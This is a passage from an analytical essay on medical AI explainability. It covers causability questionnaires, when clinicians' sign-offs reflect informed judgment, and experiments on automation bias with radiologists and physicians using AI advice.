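where n is the number of experts who called the statement necessary and N is the number of experts. It equals 1 if all of them did and 0 if half did. The cut-off was 0.49. Statement 8, on whether most people would learn quickly, got 0.08, and the researchers dropped it. The statement about understanding causality got 0.55, the lowest of the nine they kept, while the one about prompt delivery got 1. It is odd that experts were more certain of the need to ask about speed than about causality in a scale that is supposed to measure causability. (With 15 answers, 0.55 is not a possible value. Eleven votes would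 give 0.47, which is below the cut-off, and twelve would give 0.60, so perhaps not everyone answered.)

Attanasio and Mortezapour then checked whether five students understood the statements by having them think aloud while answering. These steps show that the Italian wording is clear and that experts consider most of the statements relevant, but not that someone with a high score understands more. The researchers call for further studies of reliability.

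*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) tested its questionnaire's factor structure and reliability and compared the answers with quantitative metrics. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) had eight volunteers rate deliberately good and bad explanations, and concluded that its Explanation Satisfaction Scale can distinguish them. The test was small, and a muddled explanation is much easier to spot than one that is clear but false. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* used its own rating scale. The researchers checked the explanations for correctness beforehand and showed participants the correct answer, so that nobody would rate an explanation highly because they had missed an error. This is sensible in an experiment, but an endocrinologist with a new patient has no correct answer to consult.

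### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, from December 2025, lets readers compare SCS scores with decisions. Its models first predict concepts that people have names for, then use them to predict an answer. For example, a model might detect "scale" and "plaque" in a skin lesion before predicting whether the lesion is malignant. Users could also intervene by moving a slider for each concept to see whether the model's answer changed.

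Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). All saw the model's concepts and could use the sliders, and half also saw heat maps. The model diagnosed 70% of these photographs correctly.

| Experts' explanations | Correct diagnoses | SCS score | Rating for understanding causality |
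|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and sliders | 75.0% | 0.68 | 3.17 |
| Concepts, sliders and heat maps | 81.7% | 0.67 | 2.80 |

The group with heat maps diagnosed more accurately but gave slightly lower ratings, including for causality. With six people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). No expert worked without the model or without explanations, so the experiment does not show whether either helped.

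The other part of the study involved 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of blackjack each. They played the first game alone and the rest with a model that suggested moves. Some had a model that was right 98.9% of the time in testing, and others had one that was right 81.3% of the time. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide. Players made the correct move 74.4% of the time without the model. With the more accurate model, those who saw only its suggestions reached 84.6%, and those who also saw its concepts reached 91.0%.

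In this part, the players who saw the accurate model's concepts were the most accurate group and also gave the highest SCS score, 0.78. But players who saw the same model's suggestions with no explanation gave it 0.74. Since the scores are so close, people were probably rating something other than the explanation, such as how well they liked the model or understood the game. The researchers suggest the scores may also be close because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

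They do not report whether individuals who gave higher ratings made better decisions, which would be a more direct test than comparing groups. They also cite Holzinger and colleagues for an average SCS score of 0.68, but the figure in that paper is 68 and is for the SUS, which uses a different formula. Answers favorable enough to score 68 on the SUS would score about 0.74 on the SCS. The experts' ratings were below average by that standard, though there is no reason to expect two different questionnaires to have the same average.

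### Testing what people can do

The alternative is to ask people questions that have right answers. A researcher can ask what the model will output for a new case, whether its output would change if part of the input were different, or which of its outputs are wrong. Speith and colleagues propose defining understanding by abilities, which fits this approach.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared how predictable a system feels to people with how well they can predict its output. They developed a six-statement questionnaire to measure the feeling, with statements such as "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." They then had 200 people use a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and varied whether it gave explanations and how randomly it behaved. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how often people predicted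 its output correctly. More randomness made people's predictions worse but did not make the system feel less predictable.

Self-reports were somewhat informative in this study, since people who found the system more predictable tended to predict it better. However, people who trusted the system more tended to predict it less well. A developer who relied on the ratings alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the explanations.

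People can also underrate their own understanding. Schuff and colleagues cite research in which university students learned more in active classes than in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign of failure. An explanation that makes an endocrinologist think hard might score lower on the SCS for the same reason.

### A test for the thyroid tool

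Suppose the tool responds to the grain in scanner B's images, so it flags all of them and none from scanner A. The hospital sends its worrying cases to scanner B, so the flagged nodules usually have bright specks. An endocrinologist sees ten ordinary cases, and each flag comes with the sentence about specks and calcium. A colleague sees the same cases with a true explanation: "The tool flagged this image because it came from scanner B." Both then fill in the SCS and take a test.

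For the first part, they see 20 new images labelled with the scanner's name and predict which ones the tool will flag. There are five images of each kind: specks on scanner A, specks on scanner B, no specks on A and no specks on B. The endocrinologist expects a flag wherever there are specks. She is right about the speckled images from B and the clear ones from A, so she scores 10 out of 20, no better than guessing. Her colleague gets all 20 right.

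The test needs plenty of cases in which some suspected causes of the flag are present and others are absent. If the hospital used 20 ordinary cases, perhaps 16 would be either speckled images from B or clear ones from A, and the endocrinologist would get those 16 right with a completely false idea of the tool. She might also do well just by predicting her own diagnosis.

The second part has ten what-if questions about flagged images with specks. Five are about whether the flag would disappear if the specks were erased, and five are about whether it would disappear if the image had come from scanner A. The developer finds the answers by running the tool on edited images and on scans of patients who have used both machines. The endocrinologist gets all ten wrong, which shows that she has a consistent false belief, since someone who was merely confused would get about half right.

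| | False explanation (specks) | True explanation (scanner) |
|---|---|---|
| SCS score | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Outputs predicted correctly | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| What-if questions answered correctly | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The SCS scores are also invented, but they are plausible. The endocrinologist could give 5s for understanding, causality and speed, and deduct most of her points for not being able to change the level of detail. Her colleague might say that "scanner B" left out every causal factor she cares about, did not fit what she knows about thyroids and did not help her understand causality. She is right if she takes "causality" to mean the causes of cancer. To test understanding of the disease, the hospital would need different questions, such as which feature on the screen distinguishes calcium from colloid.

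For the third part, the hospital shows each doctor 20 of the tool's outputs for nodules with a known diagnosis, deliberately including five wrong ones. It counts how many errors she catches and how many correct outputs she overturns. This test comes closest to the work she is responsible for, but a good endocrinologist will catch some errors by reading the scan. The hospital should therefore show other endocrinologists the same outputs without explanations, and attribute only the difference between the groups to the explanations. The comparison needs more than a handful of doctors, because small groups may differ in skill by chance.

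The three parts together have 50 questions and take perhaps an hour of a specialist's time, whereas the SCS takes a few minutes. Language models make testing harder because they can answer the same question differently each time. Before asking a lawyer what a model would have written without a certain clause in the file, the tester has to run the model repeatedly with and without the clause, and may find no single right answer to mark the lawyer's answer against.

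## When a signature expresses informed judgment

An endocrinologist could pass every part of the hospital's test and still sign whatever the thyroid tool proposes. The test measures whether she can predict the tool's output and catch its errors when she tries, but not whether she tries when nine patients are waiting. To tell whether a particular signature expresses informed judgment, we have to know how she decided to sign.

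### Three tests

By definition, informed judgment requires that the signer can state her grounds and has the power to decide otherwise. This definition suggests three questions to ask about any signature.

One test of informed judgment is whether the signatory would have refused to sign if the output had been wrong. A passive signatory fails this test by definition. The test should cover only errors that a competent colleague would have noticed, since nobody could catch a cancer that looks exactly like a cyst on ultrasound. It should also require that she would have signed a correct output, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would pass. A single case can't show what she would have done, but her record on other outputs is good evidence.

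*Can she state her grounds?* Her grounds should concern this patient or this contract, and support the output over the alternatives. She should be able to say something like "The specks leave no trailing streaks" rather than "I reviewed the case carefully." She doesn't need a complete theory, because experts often recognise more than they can put into words. But people also make up reasons afterwards, so the grounds she gives should be ones that affected her decision. If she cites the specks, it should be true that she would have called the nodule a cyst without them.

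Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer have causal power, which here means that the endocrinologist could have acted on a refusal. Suppose the hospital's software books the biopsy whatever she enters, and she doesn't know this. She examines the nodule, agrees with the flag for good reasons and signs. Her opinion is as well founded as that of a colleague with a working override button, but by the definition she has not exercised informed judgment, because the software made the decision. That sounds harsh, but the definition is right that her signature doesn't give the patient the protection from a mistaken flag that he thinks it does.

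### Three reviewers

An audit senior receives a twelve-page AI-drafted memo concluding that a client recorded its revenue in the correct year. She spends 50 minutes reading every page and corrects two spelling mistakes. Despite this effort, she is a passive signatory. She would have signed if the memo had concluded the opposite, because she assumes that the software has gone through the contracts more thoroughly than she could. If a partner asks for her grounds, she gives a fluent account, all of it taken from the memo. Giving her a memo with the wrong year would expose the problem, but timing her or quizzing her on the contents would not.

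An endocrinologist closes the tool's explanation without reading it. She scans the nodule again, sees that the specks leave no trailing streaks, and approves the biopsy. If the nodule had been an obvious cyst, she would have overridden the flag. She passes all three tests without knowing how the tool reached its output. But the hospital has gained little from the tool, because she spent as long as she would have without it. And if the tool can detect something she can't see, she will sometimes override it when it is right.

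A general practitioner reads the tool's sentence about bright specks and calcium deposits, sees the specks in the image and signs. But the tool was responding to the scanner's grain, and the specks are harmless colloid, so the grounds she would sincerely give for signing are false. She was not entirely passive, because she would have refused if the image had shown no specks. But she would have accepted a flag on *any* nodule with specks, including this one, where the flag is wrong.

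A doctor who prescribes a drug because a laboratory mixed up two blood samples also acts on false grounds, but most people would say that she judged properly on bad information. The general practitioner's position is worse, because her bad information came from the system she should have been checking. The first doctor might notice that the result does not fit the patient. A persuasive false explanation makes the output seem to fit, which removes the clue that could have alerted the general practitioner. The general practitioner's stated grounds would be good evidence of informed judgment only if they were true and she could confirm them without relying on the tool.

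### The argument for causability

One can set out the case for causability in three premises:

1. A professional may sign only on grounds of her own.
2. Such grounds require knowing why the system gave the output.
3. That knowledge must be causal, and it must be hers, in the context where she signs.

It would follow that without causability there is no informed signature.

The first premise comes from the purpose of a signature. The surgeon who relies on the signed report expects the endocrinologist's opinion as well as the tool's.

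The best support for premise 2 is that the reason for an output affects how much weight it deserves. In the invented example at the start, a flag raised the risk of cancer in an apparent cyst from 2% to about 8%, provided that the tool's errors were independent of the endocrinologist's. Suppose instead that the tool flags nodules only for their specks, and that she has already examined the specks and judged them to be colloid. The flag then adds nothing, and the risk stays at 2%. If the tool had responded to something she had overlooked, the flag might deserve its full weight. She therefore has to know why the tool flagged the nodule to decide how far to change her mind. The explanation need not be perfect. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even explanations that only approximate a black box can help clinicians justify their AI-informed decisions.

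As for premise 3, she could know that flags tend to accompany specks without knowing whether the specks produced this flag. It does not help her if only the developer knows whether they did.

The endocrinologist who scanned the nodule again is a counterexample to premise 2, since she has excellent grounds but no idea why the tool flagged the nodule. A defender can make the premise harder to refute by narrowing it to say that she must know why the system gave its output *if that output is among her grounds*.

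### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London complains that professionals routinely overestimate their own abilities and underestimate the value of statistical methods. In 2019, he extended this complaint to the demand for explainable AI, arguing that medicine itself does not meet that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and after half a century of prescribing lithium, they are still uncertain why it stabilises mood.

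Plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who did not. London concludes that testing whether something works matters more than explaining it. He wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks for which its accuracy has been verified.

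He grants that other professions are different. Structural engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to simulate how a bridge will behave under load. Premise 2 might therefore be a fair demand on an engineer who stamps a design, even if it is too strict for a doctor.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, provide a theory of knowledge that supports London's conclusion. Their *computational reliabilism* says that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. There are four kinds of evidence that it is reliable:

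- Developers have checked its results against known solutions and experimental data.
- The results do not depend on some artificial feature of the model.
- The system, and the methods behind it, have a good record in use.
- Experts endorse it.

A doctor with this evidence may trust a dose without seeing how dose-AI arrived at it. Durán and Jongsma add that explanation methods only move the problem to another program. A doctor who can't tell why the tool flagged a nodule usually can't tell why the program that made the heat map coloured the specks either.

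A system's reliability describes how often it is right across many cases, but does not identify the cases it gets wrong. Suppose dose-AI is right for 980 of 1,000 patients. This gives a doctor a good reason to trust the next dose, but she has the same reason in all 1,000 cases, including the 20 where the dose is wrong. If it is her only reason, she will sign all 1,000 and be a passive signatory, even though the system is usually right.

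Doctors who prescribe aspirin also rely on how it works in general, but the patient can report whether the headache has gone. A diagnosis often provides no such feedback. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, points out that if a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have become dangerous, it is hard to discover that the operation was unnecessary. It gives the example of an algorithm that rates cancers as more serious in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. The ratings are accurate at first, but if the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overstate how serious cancers are in patients who live there. To discount the postcode's effect, a doctor would need to know that it had influenced the rating, and knowing how accurate the algorithm was when the factory was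 open would not be enough. The paper also notes that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that physicians should at least be able to assess whether outputs are reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. This concedes a lot, because a doctor can't assess whether a dose is reasonable for a patient without reasons specific to that patient. Their original paper had already said that a justified belief is not enough to act on. If an algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups can say they are putting safety first. So Durán and Jongsma agree that a doctor needs more than a reliable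 algorithm before she acts, but they do not think she needs an explanation of the algorithm.

They may often be right about that. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions experienced photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. They need to know only that the camera tends to err in snow and that there is snow in front of them, not why it chose a particular setting. Similarly, a doctor who knows that dose-AI fails for patients with poor kidney function can identify those patients from a blood test. This works for failures that someone has already documented. Until someone has noticed the effect of the closed factory, a doctor can avoid the error only if she knows what influenced the output.

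### Checking the answer instead

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. For example, an AI system might be asked whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", a user must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. She can do this even if the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that the system didn't find its answer by following that path.

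This view depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "why the system gave the output", which can mean what caused the output or what justifies it. The path justifies the answer whether or not it caused the system to give that answer. Someone who takes premise 2 to require knowing what justifies the output can accept it and still reject premise 3, which requires knowing what caused the output.

If people can verify answers, even a very inaccurate system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether an answer is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the correct answers without needing to know how the system works, and sorts the remaining images herself. Her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Doing the same, Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%.

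Fok and Weld also listed 29 tasks from published experiments. The person and the AI system clearly did better together than either did alone in only five of them, the five whose explanations allowed verification. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the pattern is suggestive but not an independent test.

A legal citation is an example of something a professional can verify. If an AI-drafted brief cites a court decision for the rule that notice must be in writing, the lawyer can look up the decision, read the passage and check that no later court has overturned it. She will then have grounds of her own for citing it and could defend them before a judge, even if she knows nothing about neural networks.

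But this check does not show whether the draft has left out a contrary decision, so the lawyer would have to search for such decisions herself. Fok and Weld describe the same problem in a maze, where the system has to say which of three exits has the shortest route. A path to one exit does not show that the other two are farther away, so they expect such an explanation to help little unless it shows the shortest paths to all three.

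Suppose instead that a risk tool gives a patient an 18% chance of a heart attack within five years. The doctor has nothing to look up to confirm this figure, and waiting five years would not settle whether it was right, because 18% is consistent with either outcome. A researcher could check whether about 18 of every 100 patients with this score had heart attacks within five years, but that again shows only how the tool performs for a class of patients.

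Knowing something about what caused the output could help here. Suppose the patient ran for the bus and the nurse recorded a systolic blood pressure of 165, when his usual reading is 135. The doctor enters 135 and the score falls to 11%. She still can't verify the score, but she now knows how much of it came from a reading that is not typical for him. She could not have learned this from the tool's published accuracy. The case for causability is therefore much stronger for risk scores than for citations.

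The thyroid flag falls between the two. A biopsy could verify it, within limits, but the decision the endocrinologist has to make is whether to order one. A second look at the image is cheaper but less conclusive.

### When the system is better than the reviewer

The case against premise 1 is simplest when the system is far more accurate than the reviewer. Fok and Weld consider a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. When she is uncertain, she should clearly accept the system's answer. They call this *strategy-graded* reliance, which means following whichever party one should expect to do better. They prefer it to *outcome-graded* reliance, which counts an acceptance as appropriate only if the answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, if a bank approved two identical loan applications on the same advice and only one borrower repaid, it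 would have acted appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

Suppose the reviewer still insists on judging on her own grounds. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and her errors are independent of the system's, she will disagree with it in about 40,000 of 100,000 cases, and she will be right in about one of every 67,000 disagreements. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees, she will do far more harm than good.

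Real systems are rarely so superior. But in some studies, AI systems alone did better than people with access to them. These results contradict what *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone. And if professionals overestimate their abilities as much as London says, they may not notice when a system does better than they do.

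A defender of premise 1 can reply that professionals may have their own grounds for deferring. An endocrinologist can know that the tool is right more often than she is on nodules like this one, and she can state that and support it with evidence. Professionals routinely defer to each other, as when a general practitioner refers a patient based on a radiologist's report without rereading the scan.

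When a doctor defers to a tool, her signature certifies her decision to rely on it, not the finding itself. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* says that clinicians must implicitly or explicitly vouch for the tools they use. Doing so explicitly would be more honest, for example by writing "flagged by the tool, which I consider reliable for nodules of this type". The surgeon would then know that the doctor had not independently confirmed the tool's finding.

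The extreme example is also an odd way to defend a signature. If a system were right 99.999% of the time, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time could add almost nothing, and the hospital should probably stop asking her to review the system's outputs. But if the hospital kept the review, the system's accuracy would not make her approval an informed judgment.

### When doctor and system disagree

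Comparisons of accuracy also assume that there is a correct answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a case where this is doubtful. A 75-year-old patient arrives with sudden shortness of breath and mild chest pain. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Acute embolisms can kill up to 30% of patients if untreated, but small ones may not always need treatment, and this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs.

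Pozzi and colleagues criticise three ways of settling the matter:

- **Deference.** Parker should follow PE-TER because of its accuracy and the amount of data behind it. But she knows things that the system may not, such as that the patient is afraid of blood thinners after bad experiences with them.
- **Overruling.** Parker should have the final say. But people can be wrong to overrule a machine. Pozzi and colleagues cite a rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system.
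- **A second opinion.** Another doctor should decide whenever the first disagrees with the AI system. But treatment can't wait long, and the second doctor may recommend something else again.

Their criticism of overruling is not entirely fair. As they acknowledge, the laws and guidelines they quote require only that a doctor be *able* to overrule the system. Their stronger criticism is that these texts do not say when she should.

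They suggest that Parker could reconsider in light of the disagreement, and perhaps prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. This might be sensible, but falling between the two recommendations is not enough to justify it. If the patient does not need blood thinners at all, a short course exposes him to some risk without any benefit.

Pozzi and colleagues point out that Parker and PE-TER may disagree because they differ in the evidence they have, the weight they give it, or the values behind their recommendations. If PE-TER never received the patient's history of bleeding, Parker can largely disregard its advice. If it had the history but gave more weight to the clot, she should reconsider her own weighting. If they differ over which risk matters more, she should ask the patient.

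Pozzi and colleagues do not think explanation methods solve the black-box problem, and they conclude that no standard protocol could cover every disagreement. But Parker can't choose among these responses unless she knows at least roughly what PE-TER took into account. Their proposal therefore seems to need a weak form of premise 2, even though one of them, Jongsma, also co-wrote the defence of reliabilism.

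They also warn that agreement between a doctor and an AI system can mislead. Both may be wrong, and the doctor may then become more confident in her error. Following Rosenbacke and colleagues, they call this "false confirmation". A rule that requires a second opinion only when the doctor and the system disagree would miss these errors.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI system is less reassuring when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of questions and be wrong on about 1.2% of those. If the system shares half of the doctor's errors, they will agree on 90% and be wrong on about 5.6% of those. A doctor who signs because the system agrees with her has reason to find out why it gave its output, since the same thing may have misled them both.

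### Which premise each position rejects

All of these positions assume that a professional can still oversee the system in some useful way. *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller, 2025) concludes that complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts, although strategic interventions can preserve accountability and safety. The argument for causability, a concept Holzinger helped to define, then has an uncomfortable consequence. If no expert can gain a causal understanding of a system's outputs, no expert can give an informed signature for them. An organisation could still hold someone accountable for those outputs, but it should not present her signature as evidence that she judged them.

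| Position | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| London | Premise 2. A doctor may rely on a system with proven accuracy at a specific task without knowing why it gave an output. |
| Durán and Jongsma | Premise 2. Reliability justifies belief in the output, though acting on it takes further deliberation. |
| Fok and Weld | Premise 3. If the professional can verify the answer, she does not need to know what caused it. |
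| Deference to a more accurate system | Premise 1, unless the system's better record counts as a ground of her own. |
| Pozzi and colleagues | None outright. They doubt that explanations solve the problem, but their advice requires some knowledge of what influenced the output. |
| Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller | None. Their conclusion is compatible with all three premises, which would rule out informed signatures wherever causal understanding is impossible. |

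## Whether professionals catch wrong AI output, and whether explanations help

London would let doctors rely on a system that has proved accurate, while Fok and Weld want them to be able to check its answers. How much this disagreement matters depends on how often doctors notice wrong outputs. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals AI advice that is sometimes wrong, often by design, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

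A complete experiment would measure three things: how accurate people are without AI (a₀), with correct AI output (a₊) and with wrong AI output (a₋). If a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, and people working alone find both kinds of case equally hard, the AI system changes their average accuracy by

(1 − e)(a₊ − a₀) − e(a₀ − a₋).

The first part is the gain from correct outputs and the second is the loss from wrong ones. In an invented example, the endocrinologist working alone classifies 80% of nodules correctly. With the thyroid tool, she classifies 90% correctly when the tool is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, she gains 9 percentage points and loses 3, which raises her accuracy to 86%. If it is wrong 30% of the time, her accuracy falls to 78%, which is worse than working alone. So a large drop in accuracy on wrong outputs does not by itself show that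 a tool does harm. Several well-known experiments did not measure a₀, so their results cannot be used to separate the loss from the gain.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that reviewers still tend to cite first. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought a new AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

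| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When a wrong suggestion overstated how serious the finding was, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

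The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% over the 40 mammograms. The table does not show whether they would have averaged 50% alone, in which case the suggestions helped them overall, or 75%, in which case the suggestions did considerable harm.

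Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did measure performance without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the system was wrong about nearly half of them, missing the cancer in 14 and raising a false alarm in another 14.

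On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers detected to five or six. The readers were experienced specialists who had mostly been able to see the cancers in the same images six weeks earlier.

When the system wrongly marked something, median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the published study. But simply dismissing the alarms would leave specificity unchanged, so it doesn't explain the rise.

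A better explanation may be that the system reassured the readers. It marked every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so many of its marks indicated only mild suspicion. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did with AI. A reader who was worried about a patch of tissue may have relaxed on seeing a low score beside it, or no mark at all. In signal detection terms, the readers would then have raised their threshold for calling a woman back, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. This is a guess. Some of the change may simply have come from seeing the same cases a second time, since no group read the mammograms twice without AI.

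The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the system missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without, a small difference for such a large loss of sensitivity. Perhaps the readers often looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the system had not marked it.

### False alarms and misses

False alarms have misled less experienced readers in other experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

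These very experienced readers resisted wrong outputs, whereas the NHS readers did not, perhaps partly because the errors were of different kinds. A skilled reader can examine the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss it, but when the tool misses something, she has no marked spot to examine. The lawyer with the missing clause had the same difficulty. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle whether the kind of error matters, and the aneurysm study can have had only about three readers in each group. Still, a vendor may say that doctors catch most of its tool's errors, but if the errors they catch are mainly false alarms, the doctors may offer little protection from missed cancers.

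Another experiment from Milan measured how often radiologists changed their decisions after seeing deliberately incorrect recommendations on mammograms. They followed the bad advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. This is more encouraging than the figures of Dratsch and colleagues, but the two experiments counted different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted wrong categories, which radiologists may have chosen without the AI system's influence. The Milan experiment counted changed decisions, and a radiologist who changes a correct decision to match the advice has clearly been misled.

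### Doctors consulting a language model

The early worry with language models was that doctors did not use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a language model while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

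No one planted errors in this trial. The physicians with access to the model could have scored much better by copying its answers, so they were not simply approving whatever it said. Some may not have known how to question the model, and others may have distrusted it or preferred their own first idea. If the patients had been real, this independence would have harmed them.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its wrong recommendations. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received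 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages understate the effect of the bad advice, because the second group also received good advice on three cases. If that group did as well on those three as the first group did overall, its first-choice diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

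Every participant had taken the training course, so the trial didn't test whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it didn't test whether physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have with none. Some of the difference between the two groups must come from the help that correct recommendations gave the first group. The title attributes the whole difference to automation bias, which the trial's design doesn't justify.

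One experiment suggests that wrong AI advice harms professionals' decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The review adds that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check independently.

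How readily doctors trust AI output may not be fixed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which showing accuracy ratings beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Where people and AI do better together

The experiments above deliberately concentrate on wrong outputs. On an ordinary mixture of cases, doctors with AI usually do better than doctors alone. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion article in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which the average improvement was seven percentage points. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone, and some did worse.

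These two findings are compatible. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, an AI system 85%, and the two together 82%. The pair is seven points more accurate than the doctor alone but three points less accurate than the system alone. A hospital that compares the pair only with the doctor will see only the improvement. Whether it should be satisfied with the result depends on what else the doctor contributes, such as asking the patient what he wants, and on whether the hospital could responsibly use the system without her.

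Mammography also has favourable results. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms. With AI, their AUC was 4% higher and they spent longer looking at the regions with lesions, although sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. The Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), presents this as AI helping radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. The reverse happened with the cancers that AI missed in the NHS study. Both results are plausible effects of readers looking where the system points, a habit that is useful on most mammograms but harmful on a few.

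*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists. A prospective study follows cases as they come in instead of collecting old ones. With AI, the general radiologists' cancer detection rate rose significantly and became similar to that of the specialists. A detection rate ignores false alarms, so it isn't enough to judge the system by. Still, a woman whose local hospital has no breast specialist has good reason to want her radiologist to use such a system.

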